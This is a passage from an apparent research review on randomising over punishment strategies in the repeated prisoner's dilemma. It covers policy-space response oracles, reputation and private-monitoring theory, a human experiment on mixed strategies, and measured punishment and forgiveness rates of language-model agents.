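The case for mixing depends on even smaller differences. Against the lenient punisher, an exploiter's advantage over learning tit-for-tat is at most 0.08. If the exploiters' true payoffs there were 0.1 lower, the principal could always use the lenient punisher and get −1.21. If the true payoff of the exploiter that assumes 0.95 were 0.1 higher, the best probability of the lenient punisher would fall from 0.88 to 0.77, but the punisher would still get about −1.23. So the errors affect the best probabilities much more than the principal's payoff.

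Even the choice of exploiter is uncertain. The exploiter that assumes 0.75 earns −1.0764 against the equilibrium mixture, and the one that assumes 0.95 earns −1.0762. This difference is too small to establish from a table with two decimal places. If the first exploiter earned slightly more, the counterpart would exploit in 25 per cent of games in equilibrium instead of 12 per cent.

Mixing also leaves some exploitation. Two lenient punishers would get −1.11 each, but in equilibrium the punisher gets 0.12 less than that and the counterpart gets 0.03 more.

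The advantage is also temporary, because every pairing in the table converged to mutual cooperation in longer play. The mixture gains about 250 points in total over 4,000 steps, which is only 0.0025 per step if the agents go on to play 100,000 steps. The table covers 200 episodes of 20 steps each, whereas in the longer prisoner's dilemma runs that Clifton and Riché plot, exploration kept declining until episode 3,000. The table therefore mainly reflects the early period of heavy exploration, which would matter to a principal if the agents interact only briefly or if early losses are hard to reverse.

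The experiment gives stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular mixture. An exploiter that misjudges the cutoff loses 0.83 per step, many times the standard error. But all three exploiters follow the same hand-written design, and none learned to exploit the mixture itself.

### Training punishers and exploiters in turn

A designer can search automatically for better exploiters by applying policy-space response oracles to punishers. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response.

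1. Start with a few punishers on one side and a few counterparts on the other.
2. Simulate every pairing and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table for a mixture on each side.
4. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. The opponents do not change during this training, so any single-agent learning algorithm will do.
5. Add the new policies, simulate the missing pairings, and solve again. Stop when the new policies no longer earn more than the old ones.

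If the designer solves for a Nash equilibrium in the third step, the procedure is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003. It would run as follows on Clifton and Riché's table, starting with the punisher and its counterpart both using lenient learning tit-for-tat.

| Round | Equilibrium of the table so far | New punisher | New counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenient punisher against lenient learning tit-for-tat | Strict punisher | Exploiter, assumes 0.95 |
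| 2 | Strict punisher against lenient learning tit-for-tat | None | Strict learning tit-for-tat |
| 3 | The 0.88 mixtures on both sides | None | None |

The algorithm finds the equilibrium after filling in only 6 of the table's 18 cells. It can't always save this much work. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium uses all three moves, so the algorithm has to add them all.

In this example, the best responses are read from a complete table. With neural networks, each best response has to be trained, and if training fails to find the best exploiter, the mixture will look safer than it is. The equilibrium in round 2 also gives the lenient punisher a probability of zero, so a counterpart trained at that point would learn nothing about it. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium can overfit in this way, so they keep every stored policy in the mixture with at least a small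 probability. With ten policies and an exploration rate of 0.4, each gets at least 4 per cent.

The search's starting point is a bigger problem for cooperation. Lanctot and colleagues start from a policy that moves at random. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response to random play is to defect in every round, and the best response to constant defection is also to defect. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the search could stop there without producing a punisher. A designer who wants a mixture of forgiving punishers therefore has to include some at the start or steer the search towards cooperation.

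Several later methods steer the process toward particular solutions. In *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) build a policy at each round that imitates behaviour with high total payoffs, and keep the new best response close to it. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, this tended to find equilibria with higher welfare than the original method, and it needed no extra simulations. In *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2024) change what the new policy is trained to maximise, for example by including social welfare, and find that this affects which solutions emerge and who benefits from them. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot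 and colleagues (2023) instead change the solving step to use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the Nash welfare function.

Steering an exploiter to stay close to cooperative behaviour weakens it, which makes it less useful for testing security. It seems sensible to steer only the punishers and train the exploiters purely for their own payoff.

The designer also cannot tell from a table of whole policies whether a punisher would want to carry out its threats. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a simplified game that keeps the sequence of moves. The designer can then solve for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection's requirement that threats be credible to games with hidden information.

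Other recent work makes the search more efficient or easier to inspect. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) reduces the number of simulated games by training best responses on shared experience. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as readable code, so a designer could see how an exploiter works as well as its payoff. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to design new procedures for the solving step. It also distinguishes the mixture that guides training from the one used for evaluation. This distinction is useful for punishers because a broad mixture is good for training exploiters, but the deployed mixture should be the best commitment.

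Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs the whole mixture after training. They used laser tag, a game in which two players score by hitting each other with light beams, and a parallel version of their method that trains ten levels of policies at once. They paired policies from separate training runs and measured how much less total reward these pairs earned than pairs that had trained together.

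| Map | Independent learners | Full mixture | Highest-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Using only the highest-level policy more than doubled the loss on two maps and reduced it slightly on the third. This is evidence that mixtures work better with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't show that they resist an exploiter.

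Their results on Leduc poker, a simplified two-round version of poker, are more relevant to exploitation. Their agents mixed over whole policies, as a principal does when it draws one punisher for the entire game. These agents did better against fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play, an older method that learns an average strategy and can randomise separately in each situation. But the older method became less exploitable later in training, and Lanctot and colleagues think this is because it learned more accurate mixtures deep in the game.

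## When randomising over punishers works and when it fails

Choosing a punisher at random protects an agent only while the counterpart doesn't know which one was chosen. A counterpart that plans ahead can try to find out by defecting once and watching the response. Clifton and Riché's exploiters did not do this.

### Finding out with one defection

Suppose an agent draws its strategy once, before play begins, choosing tit-for-two-tats with probability λ and tit-for-tat otherwise. Payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ is 0.99. The counterpart defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2, and observes the agent's move in round 2.

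If the agent retaliates, it must be tit-for-tat. The counterpart has gained 2 in the first round and lost 3 in the second, a net loss of 0.97 after discounting, and it cooperates from then on. If the agent doesn't retaliate, it is tit-for-two-tats, and the counterpart can safely defect in every other round for the rest of the game. This is worth

$$\frac{T-R}{1-\delta^2}=\frac{2}{0.0199}\approx 100.5$$

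more than steady cooperation. Risking 0.97 to win 100.5 is a good bet unless λ is below about 1 per cent, so the mixture deters the prober only if tit-for-tat has a probability above 0.99. Against a counterpart that alternates blindly to the end of the game, a probability of 2/3 was enough.

More generally, if a prober loses c when it meets the harsh punisher and gains g when it meets the lenient one, the harsh punisher must have probability at least g/(g + c). As δ approaches 1, g grows without limit because the exploitation continues for the rest of the game. The loss c has to grow with it, but tit-for-tat never imposes a loss above 1.

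Grim trigger can deter probing. A prober that meets it gets 5, then 0, then 1 in every later round, and ends up 197 points worse off than if it had cooperated. A probability of about 0.34 of meeting grim trigger is enough to deter the prober, and this threshold falls towards 1/3 as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

False alarms spoil this result. If they occur in 1 per cent of rounds, grim trigger averages only about 2.0 even against a cooperator. Using grim trigger with probability 0.34 then gives an average of about 2.66, ignoring any errors by tit-for-two-tats, but it no longer deters the prober. Cooperation with grim trigger is now likely to end by accident anyway, so a prober that meets it loses only about 97 points instead of 197. Deterring the prober now requires a grim trigger probability of about 0.51, which lowers the average to about 2.5.

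The same calculation for punishments of other lengths, each mixed with tit-for-two-tats, gives the following.

| Length of punishment | Probability needed, no false alarms | Probability needed, 1% false alarms | Average payoff, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.96 |
| 10 rounds | 0.85 | 0.86 | 2.85 |
| 100 rounds | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.56 |
| For ever | 0.34 | 0.51 | 2.49 |

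Including a severe punisher allows lenient ones to be drawn more often, but its false alarms do more harm than the extra leniency prevents. The best row has almost no mixing, and it improves on the two-round punisher alone by only about 0.001 per round.

A patient counterpart can also learn which punisher it faces by waiting. A grim-trigger agent with an unreliable detector will probably raise a false alarm eventually, whereas tit-for-two-tats ignores isolated errors, so every round without punishment is evidence of tit-for-two-tats. Even if the counterpart initially assigns grim trigger a probability of 0.9, that falls to 0.51 after about 216 such rounds. From then on, the counterpart would do better to probe than to cooperate for ever.

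Choosing a punisher at random once and keeping the choice hidden deters an agent that probes patiently only if getting caught substantially reduces its payoff. Even then, the deterrent may not last if the detector is unreliable.

### Tossing the coin later, or more than once

The agent can randomise move by move instead of drawing its punisher before play begins. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player who never forgets what it has seen and done, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. A behavioural strategy, which Garrido-Merchán matches to a policy in reinforcement learning, gives a probability distribution over moves for each situation the player can distinguish. Two strategies are equivalent if they produce every course of play with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

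To convert a mixture of punishers, let $p_i$ be the probability of drawing punisher i, $w_i(h)$ the probability that punisher i would have made all the moves the agent has made in history h, and $\sigma_i(a\mid h)$ the probability that it makes move a next. The behavioural strategy then plays a with probability

$$b(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w_i(h)\,\sigma_i(a\mid h)}{\sum_i p_i\,w_i(h)}.$$

The agent randomises with the probabilities that a well-informed observer would now assign to each punisher. In the mixture of tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, both punishers cooperate until the first defection, so the agent does too. It then retaliates with probability 1 − λ. That response determines which punisher it follows from then on, so it never randomises again. An agent that remembers only the last few rounds couldn't do this, because it would forget how it had responded.

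Delaying the toss makes no difference to the prober, because it still learns everything from one response. A new toss after every defection prevents this. The table shows how likely the harsh response has to be in each case when δ is 0.99 and there are no false alarms.

| Harsh response | One draw for the whole game | New draw after each defection |
|---|---|---|
| One round of retaliation | 0.99 | 0.67 |
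| Permanent punishment | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The agent that retaliates for one round with probability 0.67 is generous tit-for-tat, with the forgiveness probability of about 1/3 derived earlier. The agent in the last cell forgives each defection with probability 0.99 and otherwise punishes permanently. A defector gains 2 from defecting and loses about 198 if punished permanently, so a risk of about 1 per cent cancels the gain. Only one false alarm in a hundred ends cooperation permanently. If false alarms occur in 1 per cent of rounds, this agent averages about 2.98, slightly more than the two-round punisher, whose punishment is longer than necessary.

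In theory, a new draw after each defection is better than a single hidden draw in this example, whether the punishment is mild or severe. But rare, permanent punishment works only on a counterpart that understands the threat in advance. A counterpart that learns by trial and error would defect about a hundred times before being punished, and because the punishment is permanent, learning to cooperate at that point would not help it. Frequent mild retaliation seems much safer with such a counterpart.

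In learning tit-for-tat, a new draw would mean picking a new cutoff q for each episode. Clifton and Riché fixed the cutoff for the whole game, so their results don't show whether redrawing would help.

### Why reputation models need so little toughness

Economists have found games in which a very small chance of facing a tough opponent is enough to sustain cooperation, which seems at first to conflict with a required probability of 0.34. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a game with a known last round. If two players are certain that both are selfish, they defect in every round. They will defect in the last round whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

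Now suppose that player 2 believes there is a small probability q that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection then has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. A selfish player 1 drives this result. If it ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, player 2 knows that it is selfish, and both defect from then on. It therefore imitates tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than

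$$\frac{2a-4b+2q}{q}$$

rounds remain, where a and b are the payoffs T and S, rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. In the running example a is 2 and b is −0.5, so the limit is 62 rounds if q is 0.1 and 602 rounds if q is 0.01. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

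The small probability is enough because the selfish player chooses to act like tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats is a fixed program and does not make this choice. It lets the first isolated defection pass, so a prober can identify it. A designer could build a lenient punisher that imitates a harsh one, but it would have to punish every defection that might be a test, so it would no longer be lenient. The reputation result therefore gives little support to mixing in punishers that forgive a first offence.

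*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) bears on how a principal could make its threats believable. In its model, one lasting player meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees the whole record. Suppose there is some chance that the lasting player is committed to the pure strategy it would most like to commit to. If it is patient enough, it then earns almost as much as that commitment would bring, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

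*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) explains why. If the player sticks to that strategy, only a limited number of opponents can fail to respond as if the player were committed. For example, suppose that opponents give in when they think a tough move is at least 50 per cent likely. Each opponent that resists must have thought a tough move less likely than that, so seeing one at least doubles the probability that the player is committed. If this probability starts at 1 per cent, it can double only six times without exceeding 100 per cent, so at most six opponents resist.

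This doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, where the best commitment against opponents who play only once is to defect. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) therefore let the opponent care about the future, and point out that tit-for-tat is then a better commitment than constant defection. But an opponent that always cooperates never sees the punishment, so it can't learn that the punishment exists. In their model, noise solves this problem by accidentally setting off every punishment from time to time, so the opponent gradually learns how the player responds to everything. False alarms are therefore somewhat useful as demonstrations, though the player has to be more patient when there is less noise.

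The guarantee can fail when players see each other's moves perfectly. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives the payoff bound for a player who may be committed to one fixed action, and finds that it is generally lower than the bound against a sequence of short-lived opponents. Celentani and colleagues note that in the prisoner's dilemma, such bounds guarantee the player no more than its minimum payoff.

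Reputation also benefits the more patient player, even when the outcome is less fair. In Celentani and colleagues' example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 2 and the cooperator −1. If a move goes wrong with probability ε and the other player is also patient, the more patient player gets close to 3/2 − 2ε in every equilibrium. The more patient player can get this payoff by alternating between cooperation and defection while the other always cooperates, so a credible threat of punishment can sustain exploitation as well as cooperation.

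*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) also discusses a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that reputations are temporary. When signals are noisy, opponents eventually work out which type of player they face. The counterpart that waits 216 quiet rounds before probing learns in the same way.

### When the players see different signals

Randomising can also give a player a reason to act on an alarm it would otherwise ignore. This use is unrelated to hiding from an exploiter.

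Suppose that each player misreads the other's move once in a thousand rounds, that the errors are independent, and that neither player sees what the other has seen. If both are certain to play grim trigger, a player that reads a defection in round 1 knows it must be an error, because grim trigger always starts by cooperating. The other player has almost certainly read the first player's move correctly and intends to go on cooperating. Punishing would end that cooperation without any benefit, so the first player does better to keep cooperating. But then the other player could defect in round 1 without being punished. Obara (1999) explains in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* that, with this kind of noise, it is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger with certainty.

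*On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) revisits a solution from Sekiguchi (1997). Before play, each player privately draws either grim trigger or permanent defection, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between the two. In the running example with δ = 0.51, each player must draw permanent defection about 7 per cent of the time. A bad reading in round 1 then raises the probability that the other player is a defector from 7 to about 99 per cent, so a misread cooperator is unlikely and punishing is the best response.

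A bad reading after many rounds of cooperation needs a different argument, because a player that had drawn permanent defection would have revealed itself by then. Two simple explanations remain. Either the player has just misread a cooperative move, or the other player misread one a round earlier and has already started punishing. Each requires exactly one error, and they are equally likely. The probability that the other player has stopped cooperating is therefore about one half or more, far above the 7 per cent at which defecting becomes worthwhile. With these numbers, each player averages about 2.83.

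The equilibrium needs players who are only just patient enough to cooperate. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) describes two ways to extend it to more patient players.

- The players can divide the game into several interleaved ones. With δ at 0.99 they would need 67, so that rounds 1, 68, 135 and so on form one game with an effective discount factor of 0.51. A misreading ends cooperation in only one of the 67.
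- If they share a public random signal, they can use it to restart the game with a probability of about 0.48 after each round, forgetting everything that happened before.

In the version with restarts, a "permanent" punishment lasts about two rounds on average. So for patient players, punishments in an equilibrium built from grim trigger last about as long as those of the two-round punisher.

Bhaskar and Obara also show that the initial random draw is unnecessary if the players tend to misread in the same rounds. A bad reading then suggests to a player that the other has had one too and is about to punish, which is reason enough to punish first. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel are the extreme case, since they all see the same price. If errors are independent, an equilibrium of this type has to start with a random draw. Obara extends the result to larger groups, assuming that the probability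 of any set of readings depends only on how many are wrong.

These results matter mainly for agents that keep learning, since a fixed program punishes regardless of its experience. An agent that meets only cooperators may learn that every alarm is false and stop responding, which removes the threat of punishment. A small share of real defectors keeps the alarms informative. A designer would be reluctant to add defectors on purpose, but might not have to if the agent meets some anyway.

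### Making the counterpart indifferent

Another approach is to randomise throughout the game. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) proves that patient players with accurate private signals can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its guaranteed minimum. The strategies are simple automata that randomise. They let a player choose a best reply without knowing what the other has seen, a property that *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies.

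A rule for the running example shows how this works. With δ at 0.99 and misreadings left out, the agent always cooperates after the counterpart has cooperated. After a defection, it cooperates with a probability that depends on its own last move:

$$1-\frac{2}{3\delta}\approx 0.33\ \text{if it had cooperated,}\qquad 1-\frac{1}{3\delta}\approx 0.66\ \text{if it had defected.}$$

A counterpart facing this rule gets a total of 300 from the start of the game whatever it does. It earns 3 per round if it always cooperates and a discounted average of 3 per round if it always defects. Its beliefs about the agent's private signals make no difference, so it has no reason to ignore an alarm or to probe.

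The counterpart also has no positive reason to cooperate, so it would defect if it had even a slight extra reason to. If it always defects, the agent averages only about 0.5 per round in the long run. The rule is perfectly safe if measured by how much a counterpart can gain from defecting, but the agent can still lose 2.5 per round.

A designer can give the counterpart a strict incentive by forgiving a little less, but in games with private signals this removes the indifference that made beliefs irrelevant. The probabilities also depend on the discount factor δ, which the designer may not know exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, the only such equilibrium is to defect in every round. An agent can therefore rely on exact indifference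 only if it knows how patient its counterpart is.

The rule above uses the agent's own last move as well as the counterpart's. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, find that such "private" strategies can sometimes do better even when all players see the same imperfect signal. A player that randomises knows which move it made and can use this to interpret the signal more accurately. This is a reason to keep the agent's own actions in its memory when training a punisher that randomises.

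### Four objections to a hidden draw

If a counterpart can read which punisher was drawn, for example because it has a copy of the agent's weights, the principal loses the benefit of mixing and can do worse than with its best single punisher. Kuhn's theorem offers a partial defence, which is for the agent to make the draw during play. If it draws only after the first defection, the counterpart has nothing to read before then, and if it draws again each time, it never stores a result that matters later. This helps only if the counterpart can't predict the agent's random numbers. Hiding the draw may be impossible under the perfect policy monitoring that Clifton and Riché assume in their theorem.

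Counterparts also cannot verify the mixture from a single game. A principal could announce that it uses grim trigger 34 per cent of the time but always deploy tit-for-two-tats. To detect this, counterparts would have to probe repeatedly and share their results. If the announcement were true, eight probes in separate games would all go unpunished only about 4 per cent of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of a bluff. But an honest principal would usually punish some of the probes, greatly reducing both sides' payoffs.

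A public record over many games helps, as in Levine and Fudenberg's model, although their result concerns commitment to a pure strategy. Celentani and colleagues consider only pure-strategy punishments, because a reputation for playing mixed strategies is more complicated to maintain. A principal could also have a trusted third party make the draw, or use a lottery that both sides can audit.

Once the draw is made, the principal may want to change it. If the counterpart has decided to cooperate and a principal with an unreliable detector has drawn grim trigger, the principal can expect about 2.0 per round, but could get nearly 3 by secretly deploying tit-for-two-tats instead. A counterpart that foresees this will not believe the threat. The problem doesn't arise in a Nash equilibrium, where the principal is indifferent between the punishers it mixes. But in Clifton and Riché's table, it is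 indifferent only because the counterpart exploits it in about 12 per cent of games. If the counterpart always cooperated, the principal would get 0.07 more per step from the lenient punisher. A principal that wants to deter all exploitation therefore needs to bind itself to the result, for example by handing over control of deployment before the draw.

Finally, randomising makes an agent harder to understand. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat did well partly because other players could easily recognise it and see that cooperating was their best reply. The principal can publish its probabilities and keep only the draw secret, which is enough for a counterpart that calculates but less helpful to one that learns from experience. Against tit-for-tat with δ at 0.99, a player that defects once and then cooperates always loses 0.97. Against an agent that retaliates 80 per cent of the time, it loses 0.38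 on average, but the result varies so much that a learner would need about 40 trials for the average loss to be two standard errors from zero.

Uncertainty about the opponent can also help cooperation, as it did for the agents trained by Weis and colleagues. But those agents could learn from many different opponents during training. When a principal draws one punisher for a single long game, its counterpart has only one example to learn from.

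### Whether people randomise

Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether people choose to randomise when they can. Researchers usually have to infer strategies from moves, and different methods give conflicting answers. Romero and Rosokha instead asked 124 participants to write down their probability of cooperating in the first round and their probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All participants had passed a quiz on the rules, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.95.

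Each participant played 60 games. They chose their moves by hand in the first ten and could override their written rules in the next ten. In the last 40, the computer followed their rules for them, and they could revise the rules once, after the first 20 of these games.

In the final 20 games, 67 per cent of participants used a mixed strategy, 31 per cent used a pure one, and the other 2 per cent randomised only after outcomes that could never occur. Of the 39 pure strategies, 37 were tit-for-tat, grim trigger or permanent defection, and about a third of the mixed strategies were close to one of these three. The largest group of clearly mixed strategies resembled a softened tit-for-tat. Its most typical member cooperated 95 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 60 per cent after exploiting the other player, 25 per cent after being exploited, and 10 per cent after mutual defection.

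People moved away from randomising as they gained experience. When they had their one chance to revise their strategies, 48 participants made them less random and 24 made them more random. Only 8 of the 38 with a pure strategy changed it, compared with 67 of the 84 with a mixed one. When Romero and Rosokha simulated where these changes would lead, about 90 per cent of strategies became one of the three common pure ones or behaved the same way as one.

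Participants also became less forgiving. After cooperating with a defector, they cooperated again 35 per cent of the time in the first ten games and 12 per cent in the last twenty. Some of this drop may come from the change in format, because writing a rule makes people think about situations in advance.

The design may have exaggerated how much people want to randomise. The slider that set each probability had 101 positions, and 99 of them produced a random choice. Some participants may also have randomised because they couldn't write a rule like tit-for-two-tats, which needs two rounds of memory. Romero and Rosokha therefore ran further sessions in which rules could cover up to eight past rounds and participants first chose between a fixed and a random response. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but participants replaced some of their short mixed rules with longer pure ones.

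Pure strategies earned more than mixed ones, and the groups closest to grim trigger and tit-for-tat did best. This is only weak evidence against mixing as a defence. The computer played fixed rules against other fixed rules, so no opponent could study a participant's strategy and exploit it, which is the threat randomising is meant to protect against. The computer also carried out every chosen move correctly, so grim trigger was never set off by an accidental defection, which greatly lowers payoffs when moves can go wrong. Participants who mixed were randomising from round to round, like generous tit-for-tat. None of them drew a whole punisher at the start and kept it hidden, so the experiment did not test Clifton's proposal.

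## Punishment and forgiveness in language-model agents

A language model can play a repeated game without being given a cooperative policy, a switching rule or a punishment policy. The experimenter describes the payoffs and the earlier moves in words and asks for the next move. The model's training text probably included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but nothing requires it to follow either. Researchers have measured how readily language models punish and forgive in this setting, and some have tried to train them to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit.

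### Tournaments against classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each player faced all the others, and over five phases the strategies with above-average scores gained copies while the weakest lost copies. Before each move, a model saw the payoffs, up to 20 earlier moves and the probability that the match would end after the round, and it had to give a reason for its choice.

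The probability of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, which corresponds to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two are high enough for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat to deter defection. At 0.25, no punisher can make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves there and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. (An older pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, played only at 10 and 25 per cent.)

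In the seventh tournament, the two newer models played against a random player, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows how often each model cooperated after three outcomes of the previous round. The first figure is the model's rate of forgiveness, and the rest of the time after that outcome it retaliated.

| Model and tournament | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
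|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, classic strategies, 10% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, classic strategies, 25% | 19% | 56% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classic strategies, 10% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classic strategies, 25% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly language models, 10% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models, 10% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models, 10% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

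GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among other language models as among classic strategies, so forgiveness rates depend on the other players as well as on the model.

Claude 3 Haiku forgave too much to deter defection. If it kept to its measured rates whatever its counterpart did, a constant defector would average about 3.06 per round against it in a long game, and a constant cooperator about 2.94. By the same calculation, a constant defector would average only 1.9 against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini. Claude 3 Haiku still finished the tournament slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini, with five copies to GPT-4o mini's three, but few of the players tried to exploit it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of two copies could also be luck.

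In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) matched language models, which they do not name, with 240 classic strategies and found that the models scored about as well as the best of them. They also changed the opponent's strategy mid-game. In their table, the models adjust after 3.7 rounds and ten human participants after 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. Some of the payoffs also look impossible. A player that cooperates in 66.8 per cent of its moves can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66, yet the table gives 4.01. How quickly the models adapt therefore remains an open question.

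### Strategies behind the moves

A tournament shows only how a model responds to the situations that arise in it. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead described each possible outcome of the previous round and asked for the next move 50 times. They labelled the moves L and R to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

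All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they handled defection differently.

- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited. Pal and colleagues call this rule Forgiver, and it is the same as Firm But Fair.
- GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, which is grim trigger with one round of memory.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played a random variant of win-stay, lose-shift, and GPT-5 was somewhere between that and Forgiver.
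- Llama 3.3 70B resembled generous tit-for-tat. It forgave exploitation 26 per cent of the time and cooperated 56 per cent of the time after mutual defection.

Despite its name, Forgiver does not recover from a slip when two copies move simultaneously. It is also a weak deterrent, because a constant defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The defector therefore gains nothing in an endless game without discounting. If the game ends with probability 0.01 after each round, however, its expected total is 301 instead of 300, because the 5 comes first. Consistent with this, Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were Nash equilibria in the endless game, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama remained so with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round.

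Llama's rule was the only one of the five that both deterred defection at that probability and could recover from a slip. But when the prompt stated a probability of ending, even 1 per cent, Llama switched to grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at every probability up to 50 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose, as theory predicts, but neither played an equilibrium strategy.

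Adding one sentence to the prompt changed behaviour more than switching models did. All five models defected almost constantly when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o still defected almost constantly, while Llama played grim trigger. Four of the five cooperated unconditionally when told "Be a saint". Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, whereas Pal and colleagues used a neutral prompt, so the forgiveness rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

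### Newer models, errors and apologies

Newer models have replaced all of these. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between August and October 2026. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message, and asked each for its next move. The table covers cases in which the offender apologised, or in which both copies had defected and one apologised.

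| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next | Apologiser cooperates after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% |

The victim's cooperation rate measures forgiveness, and it varies widely even among recent models. When Claude Opus 4.8 exploited its copy and did not apologise, the victim cooperated only 46 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that apologies cause forgiveness, because the models chose when to apologise.

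Mistral Large 3 often apologised after being exploited. In all 30 such trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then both defected. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of the other's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this after exploiting the other player, but not when Claude and Mistral did. A switching rule that relied on a counterpart's apology, even one that included taking over some of the penalty, would therefore work with some models and fail with others.

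Messages can still make punishment less severe. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an agent with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time when neither side could send messages and 22 per cent of the time when both could. The proposed explanation is that an agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation. The announcements in learning tit-for-tat have the same purpose, and a counterpart can exploit both by lying.

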